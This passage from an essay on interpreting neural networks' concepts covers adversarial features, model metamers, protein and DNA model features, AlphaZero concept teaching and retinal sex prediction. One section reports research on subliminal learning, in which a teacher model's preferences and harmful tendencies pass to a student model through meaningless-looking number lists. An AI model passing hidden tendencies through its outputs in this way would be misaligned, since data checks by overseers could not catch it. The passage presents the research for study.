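The second network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original photographs. The visible animals had almost no connection with the labels, so they could not have taught it what a cat is. It must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also helped it recognise normal cats.

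Another version of the experiment makes it much less likely that the second network was picking up a faint trace of something visible in the tiny changes, such as the outline of an ear. Instead of choosing categories at random, Ilyas and colleagues moved every photograph to the next category on the list, so that all dogs became "frogs". Anything the network learned from visible features would now lead it to call a normal dog a frog, but it still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

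Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the feature's reading for picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so its readings tend to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the worst possible small change to each picture.

For example, suppose an ear feature has a value of +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, while a fine texture feature has values of +0.2 and −0.2. If small changes to a cat picture can shift either value by 0.5, the ear feature falls to 1.5 at worst and still indicates a cat, but the texture feature can fall to −0.3, which indicates a dog. The texture feature is always correct on unaltered pictures, so training that rewards only accuracy encourages the network to use it.

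Not every adversarial example works like this. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a network, but a second network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal pictures. The original experiments show that useful, unnoticed patterns exist, but not how many adversarial examples depend on them.

### Real patterns or artefacts

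A pattern that lets a network label cats correctly may not be a feature of cats. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this problem in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). The network may have found a real regularity that human vision misses, or it may be responding to an artefact created by its own way of processing pictures. The bright streaks of a lens flare, for instance, come from the camera and not from the scene. Artefacts can still be informative, since someone who knows how lenses work can use the flare to tell roughly where the sun is.

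What people would have to learn depends on where the pattern comes from. If it is in the animals, zoologists could measure it with instruments and perhaps name it. If it comes from cameras or from the way computers compress photographs, people could understand it too, but they would be learning about cameras or compression. If it comes from the network, they would need to study the network. Similarly, a network that tells men's eyes from women's in the retinal photographs might rely on anatomy or on a difference in how the photographs were taken.

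Researchers can test whether a pattern is an artefact by trying it on pictures from other cameras and on networks with other designs. Pictures altered to fool one network often fool others, which suggests that the pattern is in the pictures. But networks with different designs usually have much in common, including their training data, so this evidence isn't decisive.

People may be able to recognize some of these patterns. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that networks confidently misclassified, many of which looked like abstract designs or static, and asked them to guess the network's answer. Given two labels to choose from, people picked the network's about three quarters of the time. Other psychologists later reanalyzed the results and found that the agreement was much weaker for many of the pictures and depended heavily on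 which labels people could choose from.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used much subtler changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two copies of the same photograph, of a vase for example, one altered so that a network would classify it as a cat and the other so that the network would classify it as something else. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the "cat" version slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

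These results count against the view that adversarial patterns are entirely foreign to human vision, but they don't show that people understand the patterns. The participants did only a little better than guessing, and someone relying on a vague impression would be bad at predicting which new pictures will fool a network. The participants also had no lengthy training, so the experiments don't settle Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's prediction that people will be unable to reason about adversarial examples.

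Developers can also discourage networks from using these patterns through *adversarial training*, which adds altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data. Features that are easy to disturb then no longer help the network label pictures correctly. Rane and colleagues cite work in which networks trained to resist such changes relied on parts of the picture that made more sense to people. These networks usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, as one would expect if the abandoned patterns were useful.

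### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples show that networks respond to differences people miss. Networks are also insensitive to some differences that people find obvious. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied these in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour science, *metamers* are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people. A *model metamer* is a picture or sound that produces almost the same activation in a network as a different picture or sound.

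To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activation for a natural picture at a chosen layer. They then adjusted random noise step by step until it produced a matching activation at that layer. The network gave the resulting noise-like picture the same label as the original. If the network's concept of a cat were like ours, a picture made this way from a photo of a cat should look like a cat, perhaps in a different position or against a different background.

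People could usually recognise metamers generated from early layers, but most of those from late layers of standard networks were unrecognisable. The same was true of networks that process speech. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't remove the gap.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Feather and colleagues' results therefore suggest that each network ignores different features of a picture, and that they don't share an alien concept of "cat". If they did, then when one network classified a picture as a cat, the rest should also classify it as one. Similarly, in the comparison of 162 networks, most of the dimensions that people couldn't name were shared by few networks. Ilyas and colleagues' patterns, however, often carry over from one network to another, so they are better candidates for distinctions that machines share and people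 lack.

A network may treat a picture of static as a cat because training never required it to classify static, so its category has no definite boundary there. The metamer therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a concept of cats that includes static. People's concepts also have unused regions, but nobody can adjust a picture against a person's brain activity closely enough to find them in the same way.

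### Numbers that carry a preference

Networks can influence one another through data that looks meaningless to people. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

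The number lists probably did not contain a coded message about owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the student was a different model from the teacher. It also disappeared when a model was given the lists in its prompt instead of being trained on them, although a model that could read a code should have been able to read it there.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting point shared by teacher and student. They prove that if a student begins with the same internal settings as its teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

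A toy model with two settings shows why. Its output is the first setting times the first input plus the second setting times the second input. The number task has inputs (1, 1) and the owl question has inputs (0, 1), so the output on the owl question equals the second setting. The teacher and student both start with settings (1, 1). Training on owls changes the teacher's settings to (1, 3).

On the number task, the teacher now outputs 4 and the student outputs 2. Training the student to match the teacher raises both of its settings by 1, because both contribute equally to this task. The student is now at (2, 2), and its output on the owl question has risen from 1 to 2, though it was never trained on that question. The student had differed from the teacher only by the change for owls, so correcting any part of that difference also raised its owl output.

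Now suppose the student starts at (5, 1). Its output on the number task is 6, which is too high, so training lowers both settings by 1. The student ends at (4, 0), and the same training has lowered its output on the owl question from 1 to 0.

The number lists probably don't express a concept. A concept has to be reusable, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model uses the numbers to tell owls from other things. The preference itself is familiar, and anyone can discover it by asking the student about its favourite animal. But people can't find it by reading the training data, because the lists affect the student in this way only in combination with its starting settings. A developer who wants to prevent such transfers would therefore do better to check which model produced the data than to look for a hidden meaning in the numbers.

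## What has been learned from models of data people cannot perceive

If the interpretation claim is right, a machine's concepts should become harder to understand the further they are from anything people can sense. Researchers can test this with models of proteins and DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. Nobody can perceive what a protein does by looking at the string. If people can still interpret what a network has learned from millions of these strings, they don't need to share the network's kind of input to understand it. This is a relatively easy test, because interpreters can draw on decades of research into what proteins do.

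### Matching protein features to known biology

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model trained to predict hidden amino acids in proteins. They used a small version with six layers and 320-entry activations, and gave each layer a dictionary of 10,240 features. To identify what the features represented, they compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, such as which stretches of a protein bind a certain molecule or belong to a known type of structure.

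They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of feature-activating amino acids that carry the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature, but Simon and Zou counted a whole labelled region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. They did this because a feature can identify a region while being active at only a few positions. For example, one feature is active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, a kind of enzyme, but it detected all 45 in the test set with no false positives. Its recall is 1 when counted by region but 0.011 when counted by amino acid, because the labelled regions are hundreds of amino acids long.

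On this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and they covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 single entries of the activations matched a concept, and they covered at most 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's learned weights and repeated the procedure, they found no matches, although hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids.

Simon and Zou also tested a few features by intervention. In proteins like collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features follow this pattern. When Simon and Zou strengthened these features at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened. Someone who understood the difference between the two kinds of feature could have predicted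 both results.

However, Swiss-Prot's concepts matched less than 20 per cent of the features across the layers. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, used many more concepts, 562 for parts of proteins and 8,714 for whole proteins. These still matched only 13.7 per cent of features, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the matched features detect a family of proteins or a type of region from a few amino acids.

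A feature that matches no label in Swiss-Prot may still respond to something biologists know. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a named structure that Swiss-Prot does not label. To describe such features, they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins that activated each of 1,200 features to different degrees. Claude then used its descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate the features. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and Claude did nearly as well on features that matched Swiss-Prot labels poorly. But a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and Claude could also consult Swiss-Prot's notes on each new protein.

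*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for each of 16,384 features in a larger protein model, including 3,096 structural motifs and 2,984 binding sites. A language model will almost always produce a description when asked, so having one for every feature doesn't show that anyone understands the features. To show that, the descriptions would have to predict new cases.

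Stronger evidence would be a feature that biologists could not identify at first but later confirmed by experiment. Simon and Zou's closest examples do not meet this standard. One feature is active at a single position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was also strongly active in a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labelled as containing the pattern, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that it does. The feature revealed a missing label, but biologists already knew about Nudix boxes. Another feature may mark unlabelled binding sites in certain bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou say these sites still need validating. They did not test any new concept in a laboratory.

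### Why databases favour familiar concepts

A feature can only match a concept that somebody has already entered in the database. Simon and Zou also dropped concepts that appeared too rarely to score, so a feature for a rare but well-known structure would count as unmatched.

Even before the matching, the choice of autoencoder favored familiar concepts. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose best features fitted Swiss-Prot most closely. They would have discarded an autoencoder that isolated an unknown regularity but did slightly worse on known binding sites. This is a reasonable way to choose a tool for finding known biology, but it makes the results a poor guide to how much unknown biology the model contains.

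The matches can be loose. A feature with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 has an F1 score of 0.53, so it counts as a match even though 60 per cent of the amino acids that activate it lie outside the concept. Some of those amino acids may belong to the concept but lack the label, as with the Nudix box, or the network's concept may be broader than the biologists'. The recombinase feature is instead much narrower than its label, which covers hundreds of amino acids when the feature picks out two. A biologist who read only the label would not know which two, or why the model has a feature for them.

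Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing features with measurements instead of labels. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features in ESM-2 correspond to a protein's local geometry. Geometry is also a human concept, but it applies to parts of a protein that no curator has described.

### Features in models of DNA and cells

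Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on the DNA of species across all forms of life. DNA has only four letters, and even experts struggle to read it directly. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's 32 layers. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for the parts of DNA that code for proteins, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for the spirals and sheets that proteins fold into. The last is striking because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA and was never given a protein's shape.

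Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* looks for structure larger than a single feature. It finds that the model's activations for different species lie along a curved surface, and that distances along the surface reflect how closely the species are related. Biologists could recognise this structure because they already had evolutionary trees to compare it with.

Work on Evo 2 also favoured familiar concepts. Goodfire focused on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that correspond to known concepts and ranks them by how accurately they classify DNA. Neither indicates what share of Evo 2's features a biologist would recognise.

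Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested one of the labels in *LAMBDA*. Evo 2 has a feature for prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's own. They tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost exclusively on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636 on average. A classifier that used Evo 2's activations directly scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The label "prophage" is therefore useful but doesn't fully describe when the feature is active.

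Lindsey and colleagues also used a range of models to search for prophages missing from the records. They found 305 candidate regions and reviewed each by hand, looking for evidence such as genes that build a virus's head or tail. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had weak signals, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. This procedure can find a new example of a virus, but it would reject a region that the models flagged for a reason virologists don't yet know.

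A match can also lead people to overestimate what a model has learned. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on which genes are active in individual cells. Between 29 and 59 per cent of their features matched entries in biological databases. But genes can be active together without one controlling another, so a match may not mean that a model has learned about causes. Kendiukhov tested whether the models had learned which genes control which, and found evidence for only 5 of 48 regulators in a test using several tissues.

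### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

In 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente used interpretability to find a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease they had not expected. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and its methylation (small chemical tags that help control which genes are active). Blood contains loose DNA fragments from many kinds of cells. Prima Mente used fragments from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's, to train a classifier on Pleiades' activations.

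Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what information the classifier used to diagnose Alzheimer's. The researchers expected it to rely on methylation, which earlier research had linked to the disease. Using probes, they could read both methylation and fragment length from the activations, but that did not show which one the classifier used. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

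Biologists already had a theory that explained the lengths of DNA fragments. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes. About 147 letters of DNA fit around the core, and the typical length is 167 with the connecting piece included. Pleiades' activations, plotted against fragment length, formed a U-shaped curve on which these two lengths stood out.

They then tested whether fragment length was useful without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and of these 2,478 candidates kept the 11 that most consistently separated patients from healthy people. A simple formula combining the 11 scored 0.78 on 25 people from a different study. The score is the probability that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. A formula based on methylation scored 0.55, and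 one that combined length, methylation and the cells the fragments came from scored 0.84. The combined formula scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't just respond to any brain disease.

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95 per cent intervals run from 0.56 to 0.95 for length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the study can't establish that length works better. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Buckner raised the same problem about artefacts in photographs, and interpretability alone can't solve it. Validation in larger groups is under way, and a biological explanation would need laboratory experiments.

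If the finding holds up, people will have learned something from a network about data they can't perceive. But the length of a piece of DNA is not an alien concept. Anyone can understand it, and sequencing machines routinely record it. The surprise was that it might matter for Alzheimer's. The translation may also be incomplete, because nine features that track length could carry other information too, and a simple formula can succeed without using everything Pleiades does.

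### Smells without names

Smell is an intermediate case, because people can sense it but have trouble describing it. English words for smells mostly name a source, such as "smoky" or "fruity". *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* notes that scientists have no established framework for odour comparable to the rules of colour mixing. A small change to a molecule can change its smell completely, so molecules with similar structures do not reliably smell alike.

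In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (2023), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues trained a network on about 5,000 molecules to predict the words people use for their smells. In the network's internal representation, molecules that smell alike lie close together, even when their structures differ. The researchers compared the network's descriptions of 400 new molecules with those of a panel of people trained to describe smells. The network's descriptions were closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's were.

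A person can check the odour map without naming its directions, by sniffing two molecules that lie close together on it and judging whether they smell alike. This tests a concept on new cases. To check a protein feature, the same person would need a database or a laboratory. Shared perception therefore helps mainly with checking. The odour map can't show whether people could learn a machine-specific concept, because the network learned from human descriptions of smells.

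The map also has a partial explanation that people can understand without a sense of smell. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* reports that molecules separated by a few of the chemical reactions in living things tend to lie close together on the map, even if their structures are quite different. Someone born without a sense of smell could use this to predict which molecules other people will find similar.

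### The variables of a double pendulum

People may not understand a network's representations even when they can perceive its input. For example, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; journal version 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a network on videos of swinging pendulums and could not fully interpret the variables it produced.

The physical state of a simple pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A single video frame of 128 by 128 colour pixels contains 49,152 numbers and still doesn't show the speed. Chen and colleagues wanted to recover a short list of variables like the physicist's without telling the network any physics. They proceeded in two stages:

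1. They trained a network to predict the next two frames of a video from the previous two, passing the information through a shorter list of numbers. They then estimated how many independent variables that list really contained.
2. They trained a second network to compress the list to exactly that many variables and reconstruct it.

In the first stage, researchers estimate the number of independent variables, d, by counting how many data points lie within a distance r of a given point. Doubling r roughly doubles the count if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface. In general, the count grows as rᵈ, so researchers can work out d from how fast it rises.

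Chen and colleagues tested their program on a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. Its state consists of four numbers, an angle and a speed for each arm. The program estimated that it took 4.7 numbers, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues used a little physics to get from 4.7 to 4. They rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs.

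Two of the four variables loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. The four variables still produced good predictions. When the researchers restarted the program, it found four variables again, but they were different ones.

The four variables at least partly captured familiar physical quantities, but mixed them together. The result looks like a machine-specific concept, and Lipson, who led the laboratory, wondered whether an alien race might describe the universe in such terms. However, when Chen and colleagues trained another small network to calculate ordinary physical quantities from all four variables together, it recovered each arm's angle with an error of about 10 degrees. It also estimated the speeds and the energy, though the errors for speed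 were large.

A simpler example shows how mixing can hide known quantities. Suppose a pendulum's state is an angle θ and a speed ω, and a network instead uses u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω. Neither u nor v is an angle or a speed, so comparing them one at a time with θ and ω would give poor matches. Yet the angle is (u + v)/2 and the speed is (u − v)/2. A network's mixtures can be far more complicated, with no short formula for undoing them.

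### Analysis without names

People can often study such variables without undoing the mixture. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, changed the training so that the variables moved smoothly over time, since the original ones often jumped. They then trained a network F to calculate how fast each variable changes:

dV/dt = F(V)

where V is the list of variables. To find a state in which the pendulum would stay at rest, they looked for values of V that make F(V) zero. They could also estimate how fast a pendulum swings and detect chaos, in which two nearly identical starting states soon move apart.

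These results don't depend on which variables the network happens to choose. For small swings, suppose the angle changes at the rate ω and the speed changes at the rate −4θ. In the mixed variables, the same motion is

du/dt = −1.5u − 2.5v

dv/dt = 2.5u + 1.5v

For a pair of equations like this, in which the first and last coefficients add up to zero, we can find the frequency by multiplying those two, subtracting the product of the middle two, and taking the square root. The mixed equations give −2.25 + 6.25 = 4, so the frequency is 2. The original equations, with coefficients 0, 1, −4 and 0, also give 4, and so the same frequency. A physicist could therefore use the equations for u and v to calculate how fast the pendulum swings without knowing what u and v mean.

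In another test, the method found that three variables could describe a fluid flowing past a cylinder, as earlier mathematical work had. Huang and colleagues treat such results as a starting point that scientists must verify, because the learned equations are approximate and depend on how much the videos cover.

The harder cases are systems for which nobody has a list of variables to compare. Chen and colleagues' program found 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for the flames in a fireplace video. People can check whether the predicted frames look right, but they have no theory from which to predict what the 8 or 24 variables should be. Researchers can still find out what the variables do, for example by turning up the lamp's heat and recording which ones change. After enough experiments, one of them might deserve a name. Chen and colleagues point out that physicists could discover the laws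 of thermodynamics only after they had concepts such as temperature and entropy. But physicists had good reasons to settle on temperature, whereas the program produces a different set of variables every time it runs, so researchers would first need a reason to prefer one set.

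## Experiments in teaching people a machine's concepts

AlphaZero suits a teaching experiment better than the double pendulum's shifting variables do, because it plays chess far better than any person. Someone who has learned one of its concepts should find better moves, and nobody has to put the concept into words first. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with four grandmasters, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite as evidence of "alien, but learnable" concepts.

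### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses a network to suggest promising moves in a position and estimate who will win. It then runs a search that uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. From this search, AlphaZero chooses one line of play and rejects many others. Schut and colleagues assume that there is usually a reason for the choice, and they look for it by comparing the network's activations along the chosen line with those along the rejected ones.

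They represent a concept as a vector v, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and take readings with it as with the dog direction earlier. The reading should be at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of a rejected one:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so only a few define the concept. The problem is *convex*, which means that a search for the best v can't get stuck at one that is better only than nearby alternatives.

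Suppose the activations have three entries and we compare two steps:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Step 2 | (1, 3, 5) | (2, 1, 3) |

Only the third entry is higher on the preferred line at both steps. If we require the preferred line's reading to be higher by at least 1 (without a minimum gap, a list of zeros would work), the smallest solution is v = (0, 0, 0.5). It gives the preferred line 2 and the other line 1 at the first step, then 2.5 and 1.5 at the second.

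Schut and colleagues searched two layers, one of which has 16,384 entries. A few comparisons would leave far too many possible vectors in a layer that size, so they also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off from it later. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

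They took the starting positions from AlphaZero's games, keeping only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, which is enough to score about 61 per cent against the other. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice is probably one that AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Choosing what to teach

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

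The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they searched for more positions where AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. They call these positions *prototypes*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

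The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They then rebuilt each concept vector from k of the human directions and, separately, from k of AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

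where the uᵢ are the directions from human games, the wᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games, and a computer picks the β and γ that give the best fit. For example, let v be (3, 4) and k be 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best we can do is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), five times that direction gives v exactly. The novelty score is 16.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions fitted it better for every k they tried. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

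The novelty filter measures what people play, which may differ from what they understand. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is hard to carry out with little time left. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to exploit an opponent's tiredness or weaknesses, whereas AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

The teachability filter has a different bias. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design and the same way of representing a board, so a concept it can learn from a few examples may still be hard for a person. A concept that needs thousands of examples or a long explanation would probably fail the filter. If AlphaZero has any untranslatable concepts, the filter may well have removed them. The experiment can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them people can learn.

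### Four grandmasters

The students were all current or former world chess champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, in three phases:

1. The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

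Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and never described any concept in words. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

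Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 that looks too small. The number of puzzles solved can only change by whole numbers, so with 8 rises, 3 ties, 2 falls and that average, the standard error can't be below about 0.32. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. If scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that a larger one would be needed to draw statistical conclusions.

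### Learning a concept or playing more like AlphaZero

A grandmaster who notices in the second phase that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and strange sacrifices might reject the natural move in the third phase and look for an odder one. That player could then match AlphaZero more often without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with such experienced players because they already look for unobvious moves.

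A comparison group could have shown whether the grandmasters improved because they had learned specific concepts, but the researchers describe no such group. They did include a comparison for their student networks, training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These learned less than the networks trained on prototypes. But the networks trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to be good chess lessons in general. This makes it harder to credit the grandmasters' improvement to specific concepts. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could easily have tested each one on another's puzzles. If the grandmasters had improved just as much on concepts they hadn't studied, that would mean they had learned AlphaZero's style rather than the specific concepts.

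One concept shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together and still stand better, but without the pawn push this trade would lose.

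In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move and later advances a pawn on the side of the board where its own king is, which chess players learn not to do. The grandmaster missed the right move in both puzzles. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four before the lesson to two out of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, a description that would fit many chess games. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also drew a graph of how the concept relates to ones that chess players already have names for, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of what the concept is about, but not enough for anyone to find the queen sacrifice.

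The concept has no adequate name, so it fails one of the four tests of understanding. The players passed the test that is hardest to fake, because they used something they had learned to find better moves. The other two tests were not tried. The players never had to say whether a new position was an example of the concept, or predict what AlphaZero would play if the vector were stronger. A researcher could easily test whether players recognize new examples by mixing puzzles from two concepts and asking the players to sort them.

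### How far chess is a special case

AlphaZero and a grandmaster play on the same board, by the same rules and with the same goal. If AlphaZero's move seems absurd, the grandmaster can play it out and see what happens. They also share many concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it was not trained on human games. A teacher can therefore explain a new idea with a sequence of moves, and a strong player will understand most of them.

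Very little of this holds for a feature in a language model. There is no agreed best next word to check an answer against, and the feature may depend on thousands of other features that no one has identified. The AlphaZero result is encouraging for engineering and some kinds of science, where people and machines work on the same well-defined problem. It is much less informative about a feature that affects, say, whose statements a model relies on.

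Even chess programs may have parts that are harder to teach to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. The deeper layers matter more for its playing strength, and the researchers describe the representations in them as alien. The drop in accuracy might also mean that the deeper layers store familiar concepts in a different form, as Othello-GPT did with "mine" and "theirs".

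### Learning to tell men's eyes from women's

Researchers have also tried to teach people to tell a person's sex from photographs of the retina, as neural networks can. The first network to do this appeared in 2018. The result was surprising, and two years later Dieck and colleagues pointed out that nobody had replicated it, though others have since done so. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* was right on 78.6 per cent of photographs from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data, somewhat less often than on photographs like those it was trained on.

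Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which features a network uses to identify a person's sex from a photograph of the eye, and to teach those features to people. They trained the network only on photographs of healthy eyes so that it couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. To get ideas about what those features were, they used one technique that highlighted the parts of each photograph that most affected the network's answer, mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Another technique altered photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained extra tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

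From these pictures the researchers wrote down 14 guesses about measurable differences. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and 9 held up. They tested those 9 on another 400, and 5 held up again. Compared with women's eyes, men's eyes had:

- a greater total length of blood vessels
- more points where vessels branch
- more branches
- more of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels
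- a darker ring around the optic disc.

People can read almost anything into a highlighted picture, which is a common weakness of such techniques. This procedure guards against that weakness because a wrong reading could fail at either of two points, and most wrong readings did fail.

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then tried to learn the signs. They first saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and picked the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the novices 52.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Both groups then spent about 15 minutes on a presentation of the signs and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers shown. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the novices 66.2 per cent.

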